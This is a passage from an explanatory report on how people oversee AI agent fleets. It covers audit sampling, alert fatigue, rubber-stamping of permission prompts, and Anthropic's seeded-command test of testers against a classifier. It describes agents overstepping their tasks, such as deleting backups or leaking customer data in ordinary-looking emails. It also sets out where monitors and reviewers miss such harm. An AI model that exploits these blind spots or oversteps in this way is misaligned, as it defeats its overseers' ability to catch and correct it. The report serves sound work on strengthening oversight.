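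The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to a disproportionate number of bug fixes by the same author. This is evidence that a company can reduce human review of routine work without immediate trouble. But both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem soon afterwards, so they are weak evidence about rare or hidden harm.

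Tracking only the share of changes reviewed can miss a decline in how much reviewers comment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed open-source pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. Leaving aside accounts that submit changes in bulk, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use in both early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those pull requests fell by 54%. On AI-assisted pull requests, the rate was 64% below the early 2024 level.

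### What random audits can find

If reviewers can't read everything, they can read a random sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose this for AI research because they worry that people no longer understand the work AI does for them. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors select a piece of research and question the people responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem. Nobody has tried the scheme yet.

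A small number of audits can be enough if failure is common. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. The general formula follows from the chance of finding nothing:

1. Let p be the share of bad cases and q the reviewer's sensitivity. The chance that one randomly chosen case is bad and the reviewer recognises it is pq.
2. The chance that one case yields no detection is 1 − pq.
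3. The chance that n independent cases all yield no detection is (1 − pq)^n.
4. The chance of at least one detection is therefore 1 − (1 − pq)^n.

With p at 0.25, q at 1 and n at 17, the result is just over 99%. If the auditors recognised only 80% of failures, they would need 21 audits to reach 99%. Animal health officials use the same reasoning, and *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures* applies a formula of this form to work out how many samples to take on a farm with suspected foot-and-mouth disease.

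The next table gives the sample needed for a 99% chance of at least one detection, assuming that reviewers recognise every bad case.

| Share of bad cases | Cases to read | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 1.4 hours |
| 5% | 90 | 7.5 hours |
| 1% | 459 | 38 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 384 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 38,400 hours |

The last row matches the base rate in the running example. Ten reviewers reading random actions full time would need about 640 working days, or two and a half years, to be 99% sure of finding one harmful action. The fleet would take roughly 9,000 harmful actions in that time. Sampling from the flags shortens the search to just over six days, because about 1 flag in 1,000 marks a harmful action.

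A single detection is also less informative here than in a comprehension audit, where one failure suggests that understanding has slipped more widely. Finding one deleted database may not help reviewers find the day's other nine harmful actions.

The formula also requires the sampled cases to be independent. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains how to correct for similarity among animals from the same herd. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the number sampled from each group and r is the correlation between members of a group. If reviewers read 100 actions from each run and r is 0.2, the factor is about 21, so those 100 actions provide about as much information as five from separate runs.

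### Measuring a rate is easier than finding rare harm

Random samples work well for measuring how often common events happen. In an example from Stevenson, a vet who expects 15% of cattle to have been infected needs to test 545 animals to estimate the true share to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The same sample size would be enough for a minor agent error that occurs in 15% of cases, and ten reviewers could read 545 short cases in a day. Measuring a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 actions with the same relative accuracy would take a sample of about 9.6 million actions.

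A random sample that contains no harmful actions can still set an upper limit on the rate of harm. If ten reviewers read 14,400 random actions over four weeks and correctly found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 4,800. In a fleet that takes a million actions a day, that limit would allow about 208 harmful actions daily, roughly 20 times the number assumed in the running example.

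Disease surveillance has the same limitation. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that absolute proof that infection is absent would require testing every animal with a perfect test. According to *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a single positive result doesn't show that the disease has risen above the threshold the survey was designed to detect.

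### Random, ranked and mixed selection

Reviewers can find far more harmful actions by reading the flags with the highest risk scores first. If half of the flagged harmful actions are among the 720 highest-scoring flags, ten reviewers would open about five harmful actions a day, compared with 0.7 if they chose flags at random. The gain depends on how well the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

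*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should rank cases not only by the likelihood of harm but also by the impact of an error, the cost of reviewing it and whether they can still do something about it. A suspicious payment due tomorrow should come before an equally suspicious email that has already gone out. In the paper's test, with capacity to review 20% of cases, this broader ranking and a ranking by risk alone nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The broader ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the test's assumptions about which errors reviewers could act on.

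A serious weakness of ranking is that reviewers never see low-scoring cases. If a monitor consistently gives low scores to one kind of harm, such as slow leaks of customer data through ordinary-looking emails, the team gets no examples that would reveal the mistake.

Reserving part of the budget for random checks can reveal such mistakes if they are common enough, and it lets the team estimate the overall rate of harm. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends giving every agent run a known, nonzero chance of human audit, which can vary between runs. The team then gives more weight to runs that were less likely to be chosen, so a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 runs. This makes the estimate correct on average even if the model that predicts which runs are bad is wrong. The estimate can still be very imprecise when harm is rare, because finding a single harmful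 run may change it greatly.

In the running example, the ten reviewers might replace the 72 lowest-ranked of their 720 flags with 72 random actions that the monitor did not flag. If harm becomes less common further down the ranking, they would miss at most half a harmful action a day by making this change. If the monitor were overlooking a type of misconduct present in 1% of unflagged actions, the random sample would have a 52% chance of including an example on the first day and a 97% chance within a working week. For harm at 1 in 100,000, daily samples of this size would take about 26 years to reach a 99% chance.

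Bodkin and colleagues also recommend reporting audits of randomly chosen cases separately from audits of cases chosen for their risk. Otherwise, a team that got better at picking out suspicious cases would record more failures and might conclude that its agents were getting worse.

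## Alert fatigue and the missing of rare cases

The audit budget determines how many flagged actions reviewers open, but they still have to recognise the harmful ones. The usual worry is alert fatigue, meaning that thousands of false alarms may have dulled their attention by the time a harmful action appears.

Alert fatigue, in the strict sense, is a decline in attention caused by earlier alerts. A reviewer who was careless from the first day doesn't have it, and neither does one whose attention drops because of poor sleep. A high dismissal rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, since even a perfectly attentive reviewer in the running example would dismiss 999 of every 1,000 flags.

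Research on hospital software often treats dismissed alerts as a sign of alert fatigue. Prescribing systems warn doctors about problems such as drug interactions, and Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite estimates that clinicians override 49% to 96% of these alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, treats alert fatigue as a "unified construct" that includes both frequent overriding and a shift towards quick, habitual judgement. But a person reviewing AI agent actions can miss a harmful one among many flags for at least four different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

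### Four effects that look alike

Of the four, the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection over a long watch, has been studied longest in the laboratory. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour than during it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that such experiments use signals that quickly disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A flag in a queue also stays in place, so Mackworth's result applies more directly to someone watching an agent work live.

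The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in an alarm that has often been wrong. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reviews earlier experiments in which James Bliss and other researchers told people that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People responded to roughly that share of its alarms, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy when nobody can check whether an alarm is real. If 25% of alarms are real, responding to a random quarter of them is correct 62.5% of the time and misses three-quarters of the real emergencies. Ignoring every alarm would be correct more often, 75% of the time, and responding to every alarm would miss no real emergencies.

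People tend to check an unreliable alarm when they can, which slows them down. Reviewers of agent actions usually can, because the request includes the command and the history of the run. Distrust of the monitor may therefore slow reviewers down more than it leads them to ignore flags.

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. It occurs even without alarms, including when people search ordinary pictures. Overload occurs when more alerts arrive than people have time or attention for, so they skim some and never open others.

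| Effect | Cause | Likely sign in review records | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time on watch | More misses late in a shift | Breaks |
| Cry-wolf effect | An alarm's history of errors | Slow or missing responses to that alarm but not to trusted ones | A more precise alarm |
| Low-prevalence effect | Rarity of harmful cases | Fewer escalations of harmful and harmless cases alike | A higher share of harmful cases in the queue |
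| Overload | Too many alerts for the time available | More misses on busy days, with recovery on quiet ones | Fewer alerts or more staff |

These effects are usually hard to separate in ordinary records. Lower monitor precision makes harmful cases rarer in the queue and also gives reviewers more reason to distrust the monitor. At 0.1% precision, 999 of every 1,000 flags are false alarms. An experiment could separate distrust from rarity by telling some reviewers that a better monitor has replaced the old one while leaving the queue unchanged. If those reviewers then caught more harmful cases, distrust would be at least part of the problem. Similarly, if reviewers refuse fewer requests later in a long coding session, they may be paying less attention, trusting the agent more or receiving safer requests.

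### Poorer judgement or a higher threshold

A reviewer may miss more harm because harmful and harmless actions have become harder to tell apart, or because the reviewer now wants stronger evidence before escalating. Signal detection theory measures these separately:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer escalates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer escalates. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. A higher c, the criterion, means the reviewer is more reluctant to escalate. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but here that word still means the hit rate.

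For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 84% of harmful cases and wrongly escalates 16% of harmless ones. If the criterion rises to 1, the reviewer can still tell the cases apart equally well, but catches only 50% of the harmful ones and wrongly escalates about 2% of the harmless ones.

Raising the criterion when harm is rare can even be rational. The criterion that minimises the expected cost of errors is:

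c = ln[(harmless cases per harmful case) × (cost of a false escalation / cost of a miss)] / d′

The fleet's monitor raises about 999 false alarms for each real one. If a miss and a false escalation are equally bad, the best criterion for this reviewer is about 3.5, and the reviewer then catches less than 1% of the harmful actions. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false escalation, the best criterion goes back to 0. An organisation that judges reviewers by the share of decisions they get right counts both errors equally, so it encourages reviewers to dismiss nearly every alarm.

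### Rare targets in visual search

The best-known demonstration of the low-prevalence effect is a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, published as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. People searched for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. The researchers suggested that people spend less and less time searching as they keep correctly answering "nothing there".

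Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many misses of rare targets happen because people press the wrong key. A person who has pressed the "absent" key dozens of times in a row may press it again just before realising that a target was there. They tested this by having 20 young adults look for a tool among 3 to 18 pictured objects. Each person completed 200 trials with a tool in 50% of them, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 1,000 with a tool in 2%. Half the participants had an extra key for reversing their previous answer.

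| Trials with a target | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the group with the key missed 27% of the rarest targets, about as many as the other group. People used the key almost entirely to fix misses, so they evidently noticed many of their errors within a second or two. They had also been answering faster before a miss than before a successful detection.

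The experiment shows that slips account for many misses in a fast task, but it is weaker evidence that rarity has no other effect. Only ten people had the key, and each saw only 20 targets in the rarest condition. Their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, although the difference was not statistically significant in a group that small.

In a 2009 reply, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still missed rare targets despite having a correction key when the images were closer to real baggage scans. Eye-tracking studies summarised by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* found that people often never look directly at a rare target. When they do, they are more likely to mistake it for something harmless than they would be if targets were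 common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

The dispute matters for agents because approval prompts take much less time than trajectory reviews. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in less than three seconds on average. A user who clicks through permission prompts at that pace probably makes the same slips, and being able to take back an approval would help only if the command hadn't already run. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a flag is unlikely to dismiss it by accident. Fleck and Mitroff make the same point about radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and they cite a 2003 study that found no significant effect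 of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed targets more often when they were rare.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with their threshold for reporting one rising by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects barely changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion.

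### Feedback and wandering minds

Whether people miss more targets when targets are rare depends partly on what they know about the rarity. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more Ts when Ts were uncommon. The 98 people who got no feedback didn't reliably miss more when Ts were uncommon, but they reported more Ts that weren't there. Cox suggests that people without feedback take their long run of "absent" answers as a sign that they are overlooking something.

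Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found a similar pattern with a medical task. Novices and medical professionals judged whether images showed blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, though the effect was smaller among professionals. Without feedback, there was little or no change. But the paper also describes earlier experiments in which just telling people that targets were rare produced the effect.

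Agent reviewers probably know that harm is rare, since most have spent weeks dismissing flags. Colleagues also tell them when they have escalated a harmless action, but they may never find out that they dismissed a harmful one. Both the rarity of harm and this uneven feedback should make them dismiss more flags.

Reviewers may also be slow to adjust when harm becomes common. In the blood cell study, some novices first judged cells with feedback, and most of the cells they saw by the end of those trials were normal. When the feedback stopped and half the cells became abnormal, these novices stayed just as reluctant to report abnormal cells for all 120 trials. Reviewers who have adapted to weeks with few harmful actions could similarly dismiss too many flags at the start of a real incident.

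Rarity may cause misses partly by making attention fade. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people complete 1,420 searches each, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Those with rare targets reported more mind wandering, and in most of the statistical models, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses. The researchers don't claim that it explains the whole effect. They also relied on people's own reports and didn't control when minds wandered, so the causal link is uncertain. If mind wandering does cause misses, breaks and varied work might prevent some of those attributed to rarity.

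### Rare malicious emails

Reading flagged agent actions is more like sorting messages than searching a picture. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied message sorting in *Hacking The Human*. Participants did simulated office work that involved 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, which means that each halving of the attack rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

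At a 1% attack rate, each person saw only three attacks in 300 emails, so the experiment can show that the group did worse but can't measure any individual's miss rate very precisely. It still extends the effect of rarity from pictures to a task that involves reading.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which the more attacks automation removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain. The same could happen with agents if an organisation blocks most harmful actions automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. But a more precise monitor should make reviewers less likely to miss harmful cases, because removing false alarms makes those cases a larger share of the queue.

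### What makes clinicians ignore alerts

Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York to test two explanations of alert fatigue. The explanations were cognitive overload, in which people have too much information to pick out what matters, and desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The data covered 430,803 patient visits between January 2010 and June 2013, with about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

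The share of reminders that clinicians accepted did not vary detectably with how many patients they had or how many visits they handled a year. However, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the likelihood of accepting any one of them. Each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a 10% fall in that likelihood.

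Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They could follow six newly introduced reminders over time, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and the researchers cite another study in which doctors' responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

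These results are consistent with overload, but they don't show that the clinicians paid less attention. Nobody checked which overrides were mistakes. A good reason to reject a reminder will often still apply when the reminder reappears, which could explain why clinicians rejected 88% of repeats of reminders they had already rejected. A doctor also has time to act on only a few recommendations in one visit, however carefully they read the list. Annual patient numbers are a crude measure of workload because they don't show how busy a doctor was at a given time.

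The drug alerts were even less informative about fatigue. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall. Likewise, if a security team dismisses 99.9% of its flags, its dismissal rate is almost useless for detecting whether attention is getting worse.

The finding about repetition is another reason to group agent flags that share a cause. If an agent runs the same permitted command every hour for a day, one flag with a count of 24 takes less attention than 24 separate flags, though a reviewer could still miss a harmful command grouped with the permitted ones.

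### The experiment on intrusion alarms

On a simple account of fatigue, reviewers who see more false alarms should work faster, dismiss more alerts and miss more real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment*, the source of the earlier reading times, tested part of that prediction by randomly assigning people to the queues with 50% or 86% false alarms. The participants were volunteers from the University of North Carolina Wilmington, recruited mainly through computing email lists and security courses, with some invited from the university's security office.

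Each alarm flagged logins by the same user from two cities within too short a time to travel between them. Participants decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst. A real alarm might indicate a stolen password, while a false one might come from a mobile phone or a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be somewhere else. Participants had a written guide with typical travel times and advice on weighing the evidence. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. Nobody told them how reliable the system was or whether their answers were correct. The researchers excluded one person who had failed an attention check, leaving 51 participants.

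| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms took 40% longer rather than dismissing flags carelessly. One member of that group reported escalating doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". The paper suggests these participants saw too few real alarms to learn what one looked like. It cites an earlier experiment in which people who trained on a queue with 52% threats later did better on a new set of alarms than people who trained on a queue with 12%.

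Most of the large fall in precision follows from the mix of alarms. A reviewer who escalates 78% of real alarms and 20% of false ones will have a precision of 80% in the first queue and 39% in the second, without judging any alarm differently. The 86% group's median precision was 33% and its mean was 42%. The two groups also made almost the same share of correct decisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more false alarms slow reviewers down, but weak evidence that they worsen their judgement.

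The study can't rule out a substantial rise in misses. Each participant in the 86% group had only seven real alarms, so a single miss lowered their score by 14 percentage points. On average, this group caught 9 percentage points fewer real alarms than the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% range for the change in the share caught, from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 3.

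The conditions also made a large effect unlikely. Real alarms made up 14% of the harder queue, far more than in most security work. Participants received no feedback, and misses didn't reliably rise without feedback in Cox's experiment either. Participants also hadn't lost trust through months of false alarms, and the session lasted only about an hour, including training. Both groups found the task about equally demanding and frustrating, whereas working analysts often describe alarms as a cause of burnout.

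Students may also react differently from professionals when cases are rare. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts who judged hip images were less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but novices were more willing. This could help explain why the students kept escalating doubtful alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, so the evidence on expertise is mixed.

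### How rare is rare enough

The low-prevalence effect is the best supported of the four for reviewers who work through a queue. Most of the comparisons Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2% to 5% of cases. Within the range they studied, the shift grew steadily as targets became rarer, with no sign of a threshold. Fleck and Mitroff's figures show that untrained searchers already miss noticeably more targets at a prevalence of around 10%. At 14% to 20%, the effect may disappear when people get no feedback and don't know how rare targets are.

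There is much less evidence on targets that appear less than 1% of the time, although many monitors would leave reviewers working in that range. The main source is a mobile game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. These frequencies are for each kind of item, and players also saw more common illegal items in between. The closest parallel for agents is an unusual type of harm in a queue where most of the harms reviewers find are familiar.

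Experiments also provide solid support for the cry-wolf effect, but mainly with alarms that are right between 25% and 75% of the time. Applying it to a monitor whose flags are right 0.1% of the time is an extrapolation. The vigilance decrement is well established for brief signals but less certain for flags that remain available until someone reads them. Ancker and colleagues' results make overload from dense, repetitive alerts plausible, but they don't show how many of the ignored alerts mattered.

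For the fleet of 1,000 agents, the shortage of review time would leave more harmful actions undetected than even a large increase in misses. Ten reviewers who choose flags at random open only 0.7 of the day's ten harmful actions, and the other 9.3 go unseen however alert the reviewers are. If they missed 30% of the harmful actions they opened, as people did with the rarest targets in 2005, they would miss about 0.2 a day. If they missed 73%, as players did with the rarest items in the luggage game, they would miss about 0.5. If ranking the flags led them to open five harmful actions a day, they would miss between 1.5 and 3.7 a day at the same rates. Reviewers' attention therefore matters more as an organisation gets better at choosing what they read.

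## Rubber-stamping: approval without judgement

Rubber-stamping is approving an action when nothing on the screen would have led the reviewer to refuse. Even an alert reviewer who opens the right flag can let harm through this way. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of backups and the user clicks "approve". A user who first checked that another copy existed was justified in approving, even if that copy later turns out to be corrupt. But if the user would have approved any command, the approval was a rubber stamp, even if the backups were worthless.

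Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. A user might read a command, feel uneasy about it, and approve it anyway because the monitor rated it low-risk. This differs from rubber-stamping because the user did make a judgement, but trusted the rating too much. Alert fatigue can make people more prone to both errors, but either can happen without it, even on the first request of the day.

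An experimenter could distinguish over-reliance on risk ratings from rubber-stamping by varying the rating and the command separately. If people refuse a command when it is rated high-risk but approve the same command when it is rated low-risk, the rating is influencing them. If they approve every command regardless of its rating, they aren't judging the commands.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how automation bias affects people who oversee agents. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. As one remedy, the paper recommends that reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI system's.

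### Why a high approval rate proves little

When almost all actions are harmless, careful reviewers and those who approve by reflex can have nearly the same approval rate. In the running example, manual approval would produce 72,000 prompts a day, at most ten of them for harmful actions. A flawless reviewer would approve about 99.99% of the prompts, compared with 100% for one who never looked. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in an earlier post) and argues that a rate this high suggests many people click through by reflex, but neither figure supports that conclusion by itself.

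At a 97% approval rate, people would refuse 2,160 of those requests, and at least 2,150 of the refused actions would be harmless. If real prompts are similar, users mostly refuse for reasons other than danger, such as disliking the agent's approach.

Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on some requests. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many more ways than a command to list some files, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The rejection rates would probably differ greatly even if users read every prompt carefully.

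The settings people choose are better evidence that they don't want to judge each command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Some of these users may have sensibly switched them off because they were working on a disposable test machine, but they still have no chance to judge each command before it runs.

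Past approvals are also a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that oversight varied with factors including risk, trust and time pressure. It warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A tool that creates a standing rule after ten approvals could therefore base it on requests the user approved without thinking.

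### What would show that reviewers aren't judging

The most direct evidence of rubber-stamping comes from seeded cases, which are known harmful requests secretly placed among the real ones. A reviewer who normally catches half of harmful requests would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. A reviewer can also miss a case by reading it carefully and not understanding it, so the best cases for detecting rubber-stamping are ones that anyone who read them would refuse.

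Decision times can show that a proper review was impossible. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute. A quick decision is weaker evidence of a poor review when the action is a short command, because an experienced developer can recognise a routine one at a glance. Long decision times don't prove that the user was thinking about the decision, because they may have been away from the screen.

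Approval rates should also vary with risk. If a team approves database deletions as readily as deletions of temporary files, it may not be looking at what would be deleted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer when the agent's work is more complex and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that review time is tracked can wait before clicking.

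### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that used a seeded case. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

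The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

With this many testers, chance could move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. Having the testers check every command the classifier allowed would have added very little. If they had behaved as they did in the study, the combination would have stopped 943 commands, while the classifier alone would have stopped 937.

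Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue or habit, but it may also have occurred partly because people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of the early ones. Shorter sessions might have raised the late refusal rate to 17%.

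### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the classifier doing well. No independent group has repeated the experiment. The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that a classifier was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

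The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have noticed the command and approved it because the environment was disposable, and the results don't separate them from testers who never read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and many real users have clicked through far more prompts than anyone sees in one session. The 13.6% is probably too low for people guarding their own work, though nobody has measured by how much.

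Anthropic also doesn't report how often either the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this study. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate from auto mode's earlier test came from different traffic and an earlier version of the classifier.

A rough calculation suggests that the missing figure wouldn't change the ranking. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse all prompts, their d′ (a measure of how well someone tells harmful cases from harmless ones) would be about 0.8. For the classifier to have a d′ that low while catching 89% of the dangerous commands, it would have to block about two-thirds of harmless ones, which would make it unusable for coding. The size of the classifier's advantage is much less certain.

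The commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command in the middle of unrelated work should stand out. Real overreach often looks like a plausible reading of the request, and auto mode missed 17% of it in the earlier test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment supports replacing habitual clicking with a classifier, but it didn't test a reviewer carefully examining one important change.

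### When people do judge

People did much better in a small experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants had no professional software background and supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

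Reviewers' approvals depended heavily on the proposed action. Only 21% allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% allowed it to phone the airport to confirm a flight. They took about eight seconds per action on average, so quick decisions can still involve judgement.

The task was easier than Anthropic's in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Overreach made up 39% of the requests, and participants only had to supervise the agent for a few minutes, without being interrupted while coding. Yan's participants also had nothing real at stake, so the artificial setting of Anthropic's study is less likely to be the only reason for its low score.

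Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. A second group saw only ten prompts because a model had already approved the other eight actions. This group allowed 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the first group. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and received about 11 prompts each, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about.

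Part of that increase comes from selection, since people who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. But even counting everything those rules blocked, 60% of the overreach in the third group went ahead. Yan added some of that group's members later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. It still doesn't support the idea that people will scrutinise requests properly once there are fewer of them.

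### Causes other than tiredness

Approving is usually the easiest choice for the reviewer. The agent carries on and the task gets done, whereas a refusal means finding another way or explaining the delay to a colleague. Because harm is rare, someone who approves everything will hardly ever suffer for it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent has two jobs, finishing the task and overseeing the agent. They recommend giving oversight to somebody who doesn't benefit from approval.

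Output targets increase the pressure to rubber-stamp. At the software company that set out to double its merged code changes, the median reviewer approved more changes without comment but did not write more comments. An organisation that counts completed reviews rewards the fastest reviewers unless it also checks which problems they catch.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an approval prompt may not show everything a person needs to know to judge the action. For example, an agent may publish a project that contains a copied customer database. The paper also cites older research showing that few people pay attention to the permissions an app requests when they install it, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Users therefore already have these habits when they start using agents.

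Reviewers may also lack real power to refuse. Poland formerly used software to sort job seekers into categories, and advisers at job centres had the authority to override its choices. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes how excessive workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often left advisers unable to intervene effectively. A reviewer of agent actions who has formal authority to refuse but must justify every refusal to an impatient manager is in a similar position.

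### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Nearly all of these pressures were present in a system the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. ProPublica, which investigated it with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm called PXDX compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Mismatches went to a medical director, who signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

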